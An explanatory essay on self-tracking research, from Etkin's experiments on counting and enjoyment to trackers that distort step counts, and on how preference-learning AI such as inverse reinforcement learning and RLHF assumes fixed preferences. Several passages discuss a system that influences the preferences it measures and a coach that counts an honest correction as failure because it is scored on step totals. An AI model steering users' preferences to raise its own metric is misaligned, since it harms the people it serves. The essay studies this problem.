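# Self-tracking research and agents that learn values they also change

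## Trackers, preferences and learning from behaviour

Self-tracking is the practice of recording one's own activities, bodily states or moods over time, today mostly with a wristband, watch or phone. People track steps, sleep, heart rate, weight, food and hours of work, usually to understand or change something about themselves. The practice interests psychologists because recording something can change it. A person who sees a daily step count may walk more, may enjoy walking more or less, and may come to care about the count. Self-tracking also bears on a problem in artificial intelligence. Many AI systems learn what people want by observing their behaviour, and some also influence that behaviour as they learn. Such a system can wrongly treat behaviour it caused as evidence of what the person already wanted.

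### Self-tracking and its devices

People have kept diaries and logs for centuries, but the present self-tracking movement dates from 2007, when Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, who had both worked on the technology magazine *Wired* in its early years, founded the Quantified Self. In an account for Quantified Self (2011), Wolf recalls that they had noticed several new practices that seemed to belong together: life logging, personal genomics, location tracking and biometrics. Marketers and planners wanted these tools to understand and influence people from outside. Wolf and Kelly hoped that individuals could use them for their own purposes, as hobbyists had done with computers. The group was a users' club whose members met to show what they had tracked.

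The first Quantified Self meeting took place in Pacifica, California, on 10 September 2008. *WHY?* (2008), a Quantified Self post from the following day, reports that 28 people came and that between them they tracked many things, including sleep, diet, location, hormone levels, sex and attention. The first speaker had graphed three years of work and sleep and wanted ideas about what to do with the graph. The attendees broadly agreed that personal data could support self-experiments. They also thought that collecting the data sometimes improved a person's life by making them more aware. Researchers call this kind of effect reactivity, meaning a change in behaviour that comes from being measured, whether or not any preference has changed.

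In The Technium's *Data-Driven Lives*, Kelly quotes Wolf on why self-tracking spread beyond enthusiasts. Sensors became smaller and better, people began carrying phones that were powerful computers, social media made sharing seem normal, and cloud computing arrived.

Consumer devices now record a wide range of data. With a Fitbit or Pixel Watch, the Google Health app (the Fitbit app until 2026) logs steps, distance, calories, heart rate, breathing rate, skin temperature, blood oxygen and sleep stages, and it has leaderboards for comparison with friends. Early trackers showed measurements, but *Designing Reflective Derived Metrics for Fitness Trackers* (Bentvelzen, Niess and Woźniak, 2022) describes a move towards scores that software computes from several signals. Garmin's Body Battery, for example, is a number from 0 to 100 based on heart-rate variability, stress, sleep and activity, and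 Garmin does not share the calculation. A wearer can roughly check a step count against her memory of the day, but she can't check a Body Battery of 40 that way, so the manufacturer does part of the interpretation for her. When Bentvelzen and colleagues showed 228 people an invented health score, a moderate amount of supporting detail prompted more reflection than either the score alone or a full breakdown.

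Advice is the newest feature of trackers. Goldstone (2022) observed in *Well-Measured Life* that far more systems measured and reported performance than coached anyone, but that measurement technologies tend to progress from detecting patterns to predicting behaviour and intervening in it. Google took that last step with Health Coach, which left preview in May 2026. According to Google, the coach begins with a conversation about the user's goals and routine, helps set weekly targets, and makes daily suggestions based on readiness, progress and the weather. Patel and Thng (2025) explain in *How we are building the personal health coach* that it also compares new data with the user's own baseline and draws on earlier conversations. Google launched a screenless band, the Fitbit Air, when the coach left preview, and *A new era for your health and wellness* (Google, 2026) presents the band's sensors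 as a source of data for the coach. Wearers see their measurements in the same app that gives them advice.

People do not take up tracking at random, which makes it harder to learn how tracking affects them. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin had 369 people rate various behaviours and compared the ratings with the popularity of matching apps on Google Play. In further experiments, they changed people's beliefs about a behaviour and measured how much they wanted to quantify it. People preferred to quantify behaviours they thought were important, controllable, not very private, and better to increase than to reduce. So if a survey finds that tracker owners care more about walking than other people do, the trackers may not be the reason, because many of the owners will have cared about walking before they had one.

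### Behaviour, preference, value, enjoyment and belief

Mara, an invented office worker, walks about 7,000 steps a day. Her phone has logged this, but she has never looked. She buys a tracker that shows the count on her wrist, and within a few weeks she averages 9,000. Most of the increase comes from walking home instead of taking the bus.

The extra 2,000 steps are behaviour, which any sensor can record. What motivates them is harder to detect, and ordinary language uses the same words for several different things. Here, a preference is what a person would choose among given options at a given time. This evening, Mara prefers the walk to the bus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses a broader notion, a subjective comparative evaluation. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes four uses of the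 word: to prefer x to y can mean to enjoy x more, to judge x better (in one respect or all things considered), to give x an advantage, as a hiring policy might, or to choose x when both are available. A person can prefer one option in one sense and another option in a different sense, as when Mara enjoys the bus more but judges the walk better for her, and walks.

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge her own preferences. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes is the standard example of someone whose preferences conflict with her values. Enjoyment is also distinct, since people can enjoy something without valuing it, or the reverse. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when someone does an activity because it is enjoyable or interesting in itself.

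Beliefs cause the most trouble, because a change in belief can change a person's choice without changing what she cares about. Someone who learns that fluoride prevents cavities starts to prefer fluoride toothpaste, though her attitude to cavities is the same. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey formalised this in 1977. In his model, the desirability U(X) of an option X is the average of the values u(w) of the possible worlds w in which X is true, weighted by probability. When the person learns that A is true, she drops the worlds in which A is false, so her new evaluation is U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X), but u stays the same. Suppose Mara had assumed that her days were active enough with the bus ride. Once she sees 7,000 steps on her tracker, she drops the worlds in which that assumption holds, and the bus looks worse to her, even though she still ranks every complete outcome as before.

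It is clearest to say that a person's preference has changed only when they would choose differently given the same facts. By that standard, her preference has not changed, though her choice between the bus and walking has. If the options were fully described, including the day's total and their likely effects, she would choose now as she would have at the start.

Some economists have doubted that changes in preference explain much behaviour that beliefs and circumstances cannot. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices, income and information, could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons to doubt this: children outgrow their favourite activities, appetites shift with hormones and age, and it is hard to make sense of refining one's taste if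 tastes never change. These are good reasons to think that preferences do change, but they do not show whether a preference has changed in any particular case. With a little ingenuity, one can nearly always find a belief that would account for Mara's extra steps.

### How economists and machines infer preferences

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. In its simplest form, this approach, called revealed preference, counts X as at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. A consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, says that if she picks X when Y is available, she must never pick Y and not X from any set containing both. Mara broke this rule when she took the bus in March though she could have walked, then walked in April though she could have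 taken the bus. An economist may call her inconsistent, suspect an unrecorded difference between the two situations, or conclude that her preference changed in between. The axiom does not account for when each choice was made, and it assumes that one preference ordering lies behind all the choices being compared.

Most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, and today they use the method mainly to derive orderings from choices and to test the axioms. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, still thinks the theory "completely untenable". The main problem is again belief, because what people choose depends on what they expect their choices to bring about. Johanna Thoma, one of the critics he answers, holds that economists often have good reason to treat the causes of choice as a black box. Both positions have some merit. A black box may be enough to forecast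 Mara's steps next week, but anyone who wants to help her needs to know what causes her behaviour, because the right help depends on the cause.

Machine-learning researchers have their own method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores actions in situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function and an agent learns behaviour that earns as much reward as possible over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects this work with economists' models of choice, defines the inverse task as finding, from recorded sequences of states s and actions a, the parameters θ of a reward function r_θ(s, a) that would make the behaviour rational. For Mara, the state might include the hour, the weather and her steps so far, and the actions would be taking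 the bus and walking.

The task has no unique answer, since many values of θ fit the same behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because every action is equally good. An observer can identify the reward if they know that the person is fully rational and they can design a sequence of tasks for her. Without any assumptions about her rationality, the problem is impossible to solve.

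Watching people is also a slow way to find out what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence, instead of making it at eight for several days while a machine records it. Learning from human feedback therefore involves asking people for their judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the chatbot is then trained to score well on that model. All these methods produce an inferred preference, which is an observer's estimate and may be wrong.

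All of these methods usually assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while the observer learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write that existing techniques model a person with "a single, static reward function". *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds the same assumption in RLHF and in direct preference optimisation, a variant that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Personalisation does not remove this assumption. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that an assistant that targets a user's currently inferred preferences still fails to account for changes in the user.

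Some of this work also assumes that a person's way of acting stays fixed, which is a stronger assumption than fixed preferences because a person with constant aims still acts differently as she learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to allow for uncertain or error-prone people made this assumption. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, dropped it and found, in a few small examples, that a machine could infer more from a person who was still learning than from one who already knew the task and made random errors. They also found that a machine with the wrong model of the person could infer her preferences badly. This is mildly encouraging for Mara, because her change of habit is informative provided the observer knows what sort of change it was.

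The assumption that preferences are fixed causes the most problems when the observer also acts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if interaction helps to form preferences, a system helps to produce the signals it is supposed to optimise. Carroll and colleagues address this with a dynamic-reward model, in which the person's reward function can change and the agent can influence it. Their model combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which suits their purpose but does not show which of the three has changed.

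### Four readings of one step record

At least four accounts fit Mara's rise from 7,000 to 9,000 steps.

| Reading | What changed | What stayed the same | Help that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | She had overestimated her steps and now knows the true count | Her goal of about 9,000 | An accurate count, and little else |
| Greater liking | She enjoys walking more than she did | Her view of how active she is | Pleasant routes and company; the count is optional |
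| Wanting the number | A high count now matters to her in itself | Her enjoyment of walking | A chance to ask what the steps were for, and a display she can hide |
| A new belief about herself | She now thinks of herself as an inactive person | Her wish to be healthy | A fair comparison, and correction if the belief is false |

A simple model shows how little the step record helps to separate these readings. Let n be Mara's daily steps in thousands, and suppose she chooses n to maximise kn − n²/2, where k is how strongly she is drawn to walking and the squared term represents mounting effort and lost time. Her best choice is n = k. Now let k be the sum of three parts: her enjoyment of walking, the weight she gives to the displayed number, and the benefit she expects from walking more, given how inactive she thinks she is. If any one of these rises by 2, k rises from 7 to 9, and so does n.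 On the information reading, k was 9 all along. She used to stop at 7,000 steps, thinking she had walked 9,000, and now she stops at 9,000. Another month of the same data would not separate these cases, because n = 9 in all of them.

If the coach misreads why Mara is walking more, its response can harm her. Badges and a higher target might be harmless fun if she has come to love walking, but they would make her more fixated on the step count if she has started to walk for its sake. If she walks more because a badly chosen comparison has persuaded her that she is lazy, the honest response is to correct the comparison, even if her count then falls back to 7,000. A coach that measures its success by step totals would record that correction as a failure.

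This raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is which changes of preference or value are legitimate, meaning that they meet some stated normative standard. Two people could agree that Mara now wants the number for its own sake but disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, since she may be quite content with her new pursuit. The second is what evidence could show that a preference has changed at all, since a corrected estimate or a new belief about herself would lead Mara to take the same steps.

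## How counting an activity changes the amount done and the enjoyment

Step counts alone cannot show whether Mara has come to like walking more. Researchers can study this by asking people how much they enjoy an activity and comparing those who see a count of it with those who do not. Etkin, a marketing professor at Duke University, reported six such experiments in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016). People who saw a running count did more of the activity and enjoyed it less. The experiments tested measurement feedback, a display of how much someone has done. In the main experiments, the display came with no target and no reward for a higher number.

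### Colouring, walking and reading

In the first experiment, 105 students spent ten minutes colouring simple shapes with crayons. Some clicked a mouse after each shape and watched a counter go up, and the others had no counter. The students with the counter finished more shapes but rated colouring as less enjoyable. They also used fewer colours per shape, and independent judges rated their drawings as less creative, so they probably finished more partly by taking less care. Etkin ran a follow-up with 160 people in which the comparison group also clicked after each shape but saw a random letter. The counter still lowered enjoyment, so the interruption from clicking is unlikely to be the cause.

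Walking is harder to study because the researcher has to count some people's steps without letting them see the count. Etkin used pedometers with an opaque lid and taped some of the lids shut. Experiment 2 had 95 students, who came to the laboratory in the morning and returned in the late afternoon. One group could choose whether to wear an open pedometer, and those who accepted were asked to look at it several times. The other group wore sealed pedometers, supposedly to test the devices' comfort. In Experiment 3, one group wore a sealed pedometer, a second wore an open one and was told to look at it, and a third wore an open one and could choose whether to look. About 71% of the third group looked. That group enjoyed walking about as little as the group told to look (4.43 and 4.47 on a seven-point scale, against 5.21 with a sealed pedometer). Both groups with open pedometers also reported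 feeling less happy and satisfied at the end of the day, though the difference was not statistically significant for the group that could choose.

In the other three experiments, participants read a book excerpt on a screen for eight minutes, clicking to turn the page. Some of them could see how many pages they had read.

The table lists the figure for people with a count first. Enjoyment is on a scale from 1 to 7, and p is the probability of a difference in enjoyment at least as large as the one observed if the count had no effect. Etkin averaged the logarithms of the step counts because the raw counts were far from normally distributed, so the step figures here are converted back from those averages.

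| Experiment | Participants | Amount done | Enjoyment | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Colouring | 105 students | 8.68 v 6.91 shapes | 4.63 v 5.13 | .062 |
| 2. Walking, pedometer optional | 95 students | about 2,900 v 1,100 steps | 4.82 v 5.33 | .030 |
| 3. Walking, asked to look | 100 students in three groups | about 3,200 v 1,450 steps | 4.47 v 5.21 | .001 |
| 4. Reading, no description of its purpose | 310 students in six groups | 16.14 v 13.44 pages (all groups) | 5.19 v 5.97 | .003 |
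| 5. Reading online | 236 adults | 12.58 v 10.56 pages (without a memory task) | 5.27 v 5.64 | .057 |
| 6. Reading, looking optional | 66 students | 16.70 v 14.36 pages | 4.68 v 5.37 | .020 |

### Why a count might make play feel like work

Etkin's explanation builds on older research about rewards. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found that children who had been offered a reward for colouring coloured less when they were later allowed to colour without one. Psychologists call this overjustification and say that the reward crowds out intrinsic motivation. In their account, people notice the reward, conclude that they are acting for its sake, and infer that the activity itself interests them less. Just mentioning a benefit can have a similar effect. In an experiment Etkin cites, preschoolers who heard that carrots would make them good at counting rated the carrots as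 less tasty and ate fewer of them.

A page count changes what people attend to, even though it comes with no reward or promised benefit. People often keep track of how much they have finished when doing a job, but rarely when colouring for fun. Etkin proposes that a counter draws attention to output, which makes the activity feel like work and therefore less enjoyable.

One test of this was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect could run through an intermediate variable. In Experiment 3, students rated walking from 1 (definitely work) to 7 (definitely fun). The analysis multiplied the effect of an open pedometer on this rating by the difference in enjoyment associated with one extra point on it, among students in the same condition. The product, −0.43 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to −0.16), is the part of the lost enjoyment that the feeling of work could explain, out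 of a total loss of about three quarters of a point.

This support is weaker than it looks, because the enjoyment score already included a rating of how fun walking was, so the two measures partly overlapped. The students also answered the enjoyment questions first. If the open pedometer had spoiled their walks for some other reason, both ratings would probably still have dropped.

Experiment 4 is a better test because Etkin directly varied how much the reading seemed like work. Some students first read that reading is fun and relaxing, some read that it is useful and educational, and some read neither description. The page count lowered enjoyment from 5.70 to 4.98 among students who had read that reading is fun, and by a similar amount among those who had read neither description. Among those who had read that it is useful, the count made no significant difference (5.57 with it, 5.18 without).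 The effect of the count differed in this group mostly because students without a count enjoyed reading less after seeing it described as useful. That fits the theory, since they had less enjoyment for the count to reduce. The count increased the number of pages read in all three groups.

In a further study, Etkin gave half of 300 people the goal of reading as many pages as possible. The page count reduced enjoyment for people without the goal but seemed to increase it for those with the goal, though the evidence for the increase was weak (p = .079). The same display may therefore spoil a novel for someone who reads for pleasure and encourage someone who wants to finish a textbook.

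Distraction is the main rival explanation. In Experiment 5, half the participants had to remember an eight-digit number while they read. They felt less absorbed in the text but did not enjoy it significantly less, so distraction alone does not seem to explain the effect of the count.

### What happened when the count disappeared

In Experiment 5, everyone read for two more minutes with no page count. People who had seen the count earlier read 3.75 pages on average, compared with 4.20 for people who had never seen it (p = .034). Etkin concludes that the count had undermined readers' intrinsic motivation.

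Both groups sped up from their earlier pace, but the people who had seen the count sped up less. They went from about 1.4 pages a minute to about 1.9, while the others went from about 1.3 to 2.1. This result is suggestive, but it does not show that anyone gave up, because everybody read for the full two minutes. Those who had seen the count read more slowly than the others, and might even have read more attentively.

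Experiment 6 came closer to measuring whether people wanted to continue. After eight minutes, participants could keep reading or do something else. Of those who had had access to a count, 27.3% kept reading, compared with 48.5% of the rest. The statistics are doubtful, however. The percentages match 9 and 16 people in two groups of 33, and a standard chi-squared test on those numbers gives 3.16, with a p-value of about .08. Etkin's manuscript reports 4.19 and .041. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it could well be due to chance.

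### Choosing a count and predicting its effect

Counting can also harm people who choose it. In Experiment 2, the harm appeared among students who had accepted a pedometer when they could have refused. In Experiment 6, participants could see their page count only by moving the mouse over a small box, and 94% of them did so, on average between two and three times. In *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Etkin says that "the very people who self-select into measurement" are the ones it hurts.

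Etkin offered 54 students a pedometer and 50 took one, so the volunteers were almost the whole group. The experiment shows that choosing freely to track does not protect people from losing enjoyment, but it is weak evidence about people who buy a tracker. Pan and colleagues found that people prefer to count what matters to them, so many buyers will have a goal in mind. Etkin's study of goals suggests that counting may not reduce their enjoyment and may even increase it.

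People are also poor at predicting the effect. When Etkin offered 104 people the chance to have their steps counted, 88% wanted it, and as a group they expected the count to make walking more enjoyable. In the experiments, counting made walking less enjoyable. Majorities in similar groups wanted a count of pages read (74%) or shapes coloured (70%), and those groups expected it to make no difference to their enjoyment. Different people made the predictions and took part in the walking experiments, so this compares averages, but the error about walking is large and in the wrong direction. The error matters for anyone who treats a choice as evidence of what is good for the chooser. Mara's purchase shows that she wanted a tracker, but it is not good evidence that the tracker makes her walks more pleasant.

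### How far to trust the numbers

In Experiment 2, the average logarithm of the step count was 7.97 for students with an open pedometer and 7.01 for those with a sealed one, which correspond to about 2,900 and 1,100 steps. If these figures describe how far the students walked, glancing at a pedometer a few times in one day multiplied their walking by 2.6, which is hard to believe.

The spread of the data suggests that faulty pedometers could also explain the difference. The logarithms of the step counts had a standard deviation of 1.84 in the sealed group and 1.11 in the open group. One standard deviation below the sealed group's average is fewer than 200 steps between morning and late afternoon. A few pedometers that recorded almost nothing would sharply lower an average of logarithms, and students with sealed pedometers would be less likely to notice the fault because they couldn't see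 the count. If the logarithms followed a normal curve, the ordinary averages would be in the reverse order, at roughly 6,000 steps for the sealed group and 5,400 for the open one. Experiment 2 is therefore poor evidence about how much a count increases walking, though its enjoyment ratings do not depend on the pedometers' accuracy.

Those enjoyment ratings have a different weakness, which is that only two of their six p-values are below .01. Two others are between .02 and .03, and two are slightly above .05. If the effect were real and each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting it, more than half should fall below .01. Six results are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is typical of small samples and a modest effect, and significant results from such samples tend to exaggerate the effect. The manuscript also probably contains a copying error, since the mediation result for Experiment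 5 has the wrong sign and repeats the figures of a different statistic from Experiment 4. Consumer research in general has a poor replication record. When the statistics blog Data Colada tried to repeat ten studies from two leading marketing journals, including the one that published Etkin's article, most of the findings did not replicate.

A sealed pedometer is also an imperfect control, because wearing any device may change how much people walk. Clemes and Parker (2014), in *Increasing our understanding of reactivity to pedometers in adults*, gave 63 people a sealed pedometer for a week and called it a "Body Posture Monitor", to get a baseline from people who did not know their steps were being counted. The participants walked most when they later wore an open pedometer and also wrote down their counts. Brigham Young University's *Wearing a pedometer—even if you don’t look at it—may boost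 step counts* describes a study of 90 people whose phones had already recorded their steps for some weeks. Those who then received a pedometer without a display walked more than before. Comparing open pedometers with sealed ones therefore measures the effect of seeing the count, but may miss an effect of wearing the device.

Arigo and colleagues (2026) looked for reactivity in physical activity data and found no pattern that met both of their criteria for significance, although steps in one small study declined somewhat over the days of observation. We would expect a decline if people walked more at first and then forgot about the device. If there is no decline, people may never have reacted, or they may have reacted and kept walking more.

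### The behaviour analysts' objection

Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, criticise Etkin's conclusions from the standpoint of behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that explains behaviour by its consequences and relies on counting it. They had a professional stake, because if counting an activity makes it less enjoyable, their own methods may do harm. They object that Etkin paid the participants, so the tasks may not have been interesting to begin with, and that ten minutes of colouring is weak evidence about a hobby someone has kept up for years. They add that the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. They also dispute the research on rewards behind Etkin's theory, because some meta-analyses have found that rewards undermine interest, while others have found that they can increase interest, enjoyment and even creativity.

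The point about duration is the strongest of these. Etkin paid both groups, so payment cannot explain the difference between them, but it does make the results harder to apply to activities people choose for themselves. The overlap between the groups is real, but it is not a flaw in the experiments. In the colouring experiment, a randomly chosen student without a counter would have enjoyed the task more than a randomly chosen student with one about 60% of the time. That is a modest average effect, so there could be many people whom counting does not bother at all.

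Flora and Brown also surveyed 34 committed cyclists and triathletes at a training camp in Mallorca and a triathlon club in Ohio. All but two used a bike computer, which shows data such as speed, distance and heart rate. They rated cycling as highly enjoyable (about 6.6 out of 7), and on average they thought the computer made it more enjoyable. Flora and Brown write that this refutes the claim that counting undermines enjoyment, but it refutes only the claim that counting always does, which Etkin did not make. People whose bike computers had spoiled cycling for them would be less likely to attend a training camp, and the survey had no comparison group. The cyclists were also judging for themselves how the device affected their enjoyment, and Etkin's respondents had misjudged something similar. *The double-edged sword of self-tracking* lists effects that researchers have reported among athletes,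 including reduced enjoyment of movement and a sense of being controlled by numbers, as well as joy and pride.

### When feedback is useful to the person

Jin, Halvari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Self-tracking in effortful activities* that Etkin's participants benefited so little from having their coloured shapes counted because colouring is easy for any adult, so the count was no sign of ability. On a hard task, a rising count is a sign of ability. Their argument relies on cognitive evaluation theory, which holds that feedback raises enjoyment when it makes people feel competent and lowers it when they feel that it pressures them towards a particular result.

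Jin and colleagues ran three experiments with demanding tasks. In the first, 222 American adults solved riddles for six minutes, either with or without a running record. Across the experiments, tracking raised women's sense of competence, enjoyment and energy more than men's. The researchers had predicted this because they reasoned that women more often underestimate their abilities and so gain more from accurate feedback. As expected, the benefit to women shrank when the researchers first led them to overestimate themselves. This difference between women and men does not show that tracking a hard task helps everyone, but it makes it unlikely that counting has one fixed effect on enjoyment.

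Similarly, *Wellbeing in the Making* (Karapanos and colleagues, 2016) found that some owners of activity trackers still enjoyed the numbers after prolonged use. One said that "seeing the numbers stack up makes me feel healthier". *A field experiment on gamification of physical activity* (2024) randomly assigned tracker users to competitive, cooperative or mixed games, or to plain tracking. After four weeks, the games had made no difference to intrinsic motivation. Everyone in the experiment had a tracker, so it did not test the effect of tracking itself.

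This suggests that the effect of Mara's tracker depends on why she walks and what she learns from the number. If she is recovering from an operation, 2,000 extra steps are an achievement she may be glad to see, but if she walks home to clear her head, the same display may give her one more thing to keep up with.

### Adolescents with Fitbits

Studies in schools follow people for weeks, which partly answers the complaint about brief tasks. In *The motivational impact of wearable healthy lifestyle technologies*, Kerner and Goodyear (2017) gave pupils aged 13 and 14 at two British schools a Fitbit for eight weeks and collected complete questionnaires from 84 of them. The questionnaires measured autonomous motivation (being active because it is fun or because one values the benefits), controlled motivation (acting from guilt or pressure) and amotivation (seeing no reason to be active).

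The pupils' autonomous motivation fell from 3.00 to 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their amotivation rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Controlled motivation barely changed. Boys accounted for most of the fall in autonomous motivation, dropping from 2.93 to 2.54, while girls dropped from 3.07 to 2.99. In group interviews, the pupils talked about competing with friends and about the device's standard target of 10,000 steps. One had walked up and down a corridor before bed to avoid losing. Many were bored with the Fitbit after about four weeks.

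Kerner and Goodyear had no control group, so their finding may not be Etkin's result over a longer period. Motivation might have declined over those eight weeks anyway, for instance because of the season or the school timetable. The pupils also had a target and a leaderboard, so any effect of the count can't be separated from that of the competition. Autonomous motivation includes valuing the benefits of exercise, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the pupils enjoyed it less.

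Other studies of young people had mixed results. In a later study by Kerner and colleagues, *Health wearables in adolescents*, motivation again worsened, but not significantly. The pupils did significantly less moderate or vigorous activity after wearing a Fitbit, yet they were more satisfied with their bodies. *Effect of commercial wearables and digital behaviour change resources* reports a randomised trial at schools in disadvantaged areas. Six months after the programme ended, the pupils who had received trackers were less active than the control group, and the boys accounted for the difference. By contrast, *Effect of an activity wristband-based intermittent teaching unit in Physical Education* found gains in autonomous motivation in a randomised trial that made wristbands part of physical education lessons. After the lessons, pupils only had to do the best they could each day. The lessons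 and personal target may explain the better result, but the two trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

The later Kerner study cites research in which 42 adults reported more enjoyment after eight weeks with a Nike Fuelband. *Supporting Autonomous Motivation for Physical Activity With Chatbots During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a tracker study by Busch and colleagues that, like Kerner and Goodyear's, found less autonomous motivation and more amotivation.

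### How much trackers raise activity, and for how long

The evidence that trackers increase activity is much better than the evidence about enjoyment, at least for the first few months. *Effectiveness of interventions using activity trackers and smartphone applications*, a recent meta-analysis, combined 37 trials with 3,670 older adults who had health conditions. In the short term, people with trackers averaged 1,671 more steps a day than people with little or no intervention. The trials varied so much that the reviewers rated the certainty of this figure as very low. In the 29 high-quality trials, the gain was 1,497 steps.

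The gain seems to shrink with time. Only three of those trials followed people into the intermediate term, and their combined estimate was 1,048 extra steps, with a confidence interval from a loss of 963 to a gain of 3,058. *Effects of the ‘10,000 Steps Duesseldorf’ intervention promoting physical activity* cites an earlier meta-analysis of 28 trials in which programmes of up to 12 weeks added 1,358 steps a day and longer ones added 522. In another review of older adults, *Wearable Activity Tracker–Based Interventions for Physical Activity, Body Composition, and Physical Function*, the gain was 0.58 standard deviations immediately after the programme and 0.23 at a short-term follow-up.

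The findings are not entirely consistent. *The effectiveness of digital physical activity interventions in older adults* describes a review of wearables that found an effect at six months but not at three, with only a handful of studies behind each result. Most programmes also provided more than a tracker. In *Efficacy of activity tracker-based interventions and their behavioral components*, gains were most common when people also had goals and feedback on their progress, but the programmes that failed had often included these too. The only long-term trial in that review found no gain.

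The effect of counting steps could fade if counting gradually made walking less enjoyable. Woolley and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, found that people with more intrinsic motivation kept to their goals better, and that increasing this motivation improved adherence. But people may also stop wearing a tracker because the novelty has worn off or the battery is flat. The pooled results here are step totals, so they can't be used to tell which of these explains any fading.

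### When more activity goes with less enjoyment

Etkin's individual numbers are uncertain, but the central pattern, in which counting an activity makes people do more of it and enjoy it less, appeared with three activities. Even if it holds for only some people, it is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from behaviour. In the simple model of Mara's walking, suppose she starts with an enjoyment of 5, a weight of 0 on the displayed number and an expected benefit of 2, which makes 7,000 steps. The tracker then raises the weight of the number to 3 and lowers her enjoyment to 4, so she walks 9,000 steps. An observer who assumes that only enjoyment can vary will conclude that it rose by 2, when it fell by 1. If Mara then took the tracker off and the number stopped mattering to her, she would walk 6,000 steps, fewer than before she bought it.

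Every additional day at 9,000 steps would make the observer more confident that Mara loves walking. Her choice to wear the tracker would seem to confirm it, as would her own forecast if someone had asked for one beforehand. In her experiments, Etkin detected the problem mainly by asking people afterwards how much they had enjoyed themselves. These ratings also reflect more than liking, since a step count, even a false one, can change how active and healthy people believe they are.

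## Changed beliefs about oneself mistaken for changed preferences

Suppose a faulty tracker misses 40% of Mara's steps. She walks 9,000 a day, sees 5,400 and decides that she must be unfit. That week she signs up for an exercise class she has always ignored. She may want the same things as before and be acting on a mistaken belief about her fitness, but an observer might conclude that she has come to like exercise.

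Suppose the class is worth 6 to Mara if she is unfit and 2 if she is fit, and an evening at home is worth 4 either way. At first she thinks there is a 25% chance that she is unfit, so the class is worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3 and she stays at home. The faulty count raises that chance to 75%, which makes the class worth 5, and she goes. A second Mara has a working tracker and still puts the chance at 25%, but she has come to like classes. The class is worth 8 to her if she is unfit and 4 if she is fit, which also averages 5. Both women make the same choice by the same margin. If someone repairs the faulty tracker, the first goes back to her evenings at home, while the second keeps going to the class.

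A belief about oneself can also change how a person feels, regardless of what she then does. In RAND's *When My Sleep Tracker Glitched* (2025), a researcher who has studied sleep for 20 years describes getting a score of 35% one morning from a mattress sensor that normally gave 90 to 95%. The researcher began to wonder about coming down with something. Experimenters who study such effects have to change what people believe about themselves without changing the facts, so they give false feedback.

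### Five weeks with an altered step count

Zahrt and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Affect, Behavior, and Health*, gave 162 adults an Apple Watch for five weeks. The participants got most of their exercise from walking and had little experience with trackers. They thought they were helping to develop more accurate tracking software. In the first week, the watch recorded their steps without showing them the count. For the other four weeks, one group saw an accurate count, a second saw a count lowered by 40%, and a third saw one raised by 40%. A fourth group saw an accurate count and took a short online course about beliefs. Each group had 40 or 41 people.

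The researchers studied what they call the activity adequacy mindset, a person's belief about whether she is active enough and what her activity does for her health. The table shows each group's average change from before the feedback began. The p-values are for the difference between the group shown a lowered count and the group shown an accurate one.

| Measure | Accurate count | Lowered count | Raised count | p |
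|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's activity is adequate (1 to 7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 | .01 |
| Mental health (1 to 5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 | .03 |
| Self-esteem (1 to 5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | .03 |
| Negative mood (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.06 | .07 |
| Healthy produce eaten (self-reported) | +0.38 | −0.21 | 0.00 | .005 |
| High-fat food eaten (self-reported) | −0.37 | +0.20 | −0.25 | .01 |
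| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.36 | +1.70 | +0.95 | .048 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.76 | +3.90 | +3.55 | .049 |
| Steps per day | +211 | 0 | −275 | .67 |

People who saw their true step count came to think better of their activity, probably because of the kind of people who took part. The trial's public registration, Stanford University's *Effects of Physical Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Health and Wellbeing*, lists low self-reported activity as a condition of entry. Yet participants averaged 7,066 steps a day in the first week, against an American average of 4,774. Many had apparently underestimated their activity, so the true count was good news for them, but it might not be for a typical tracker buyer.

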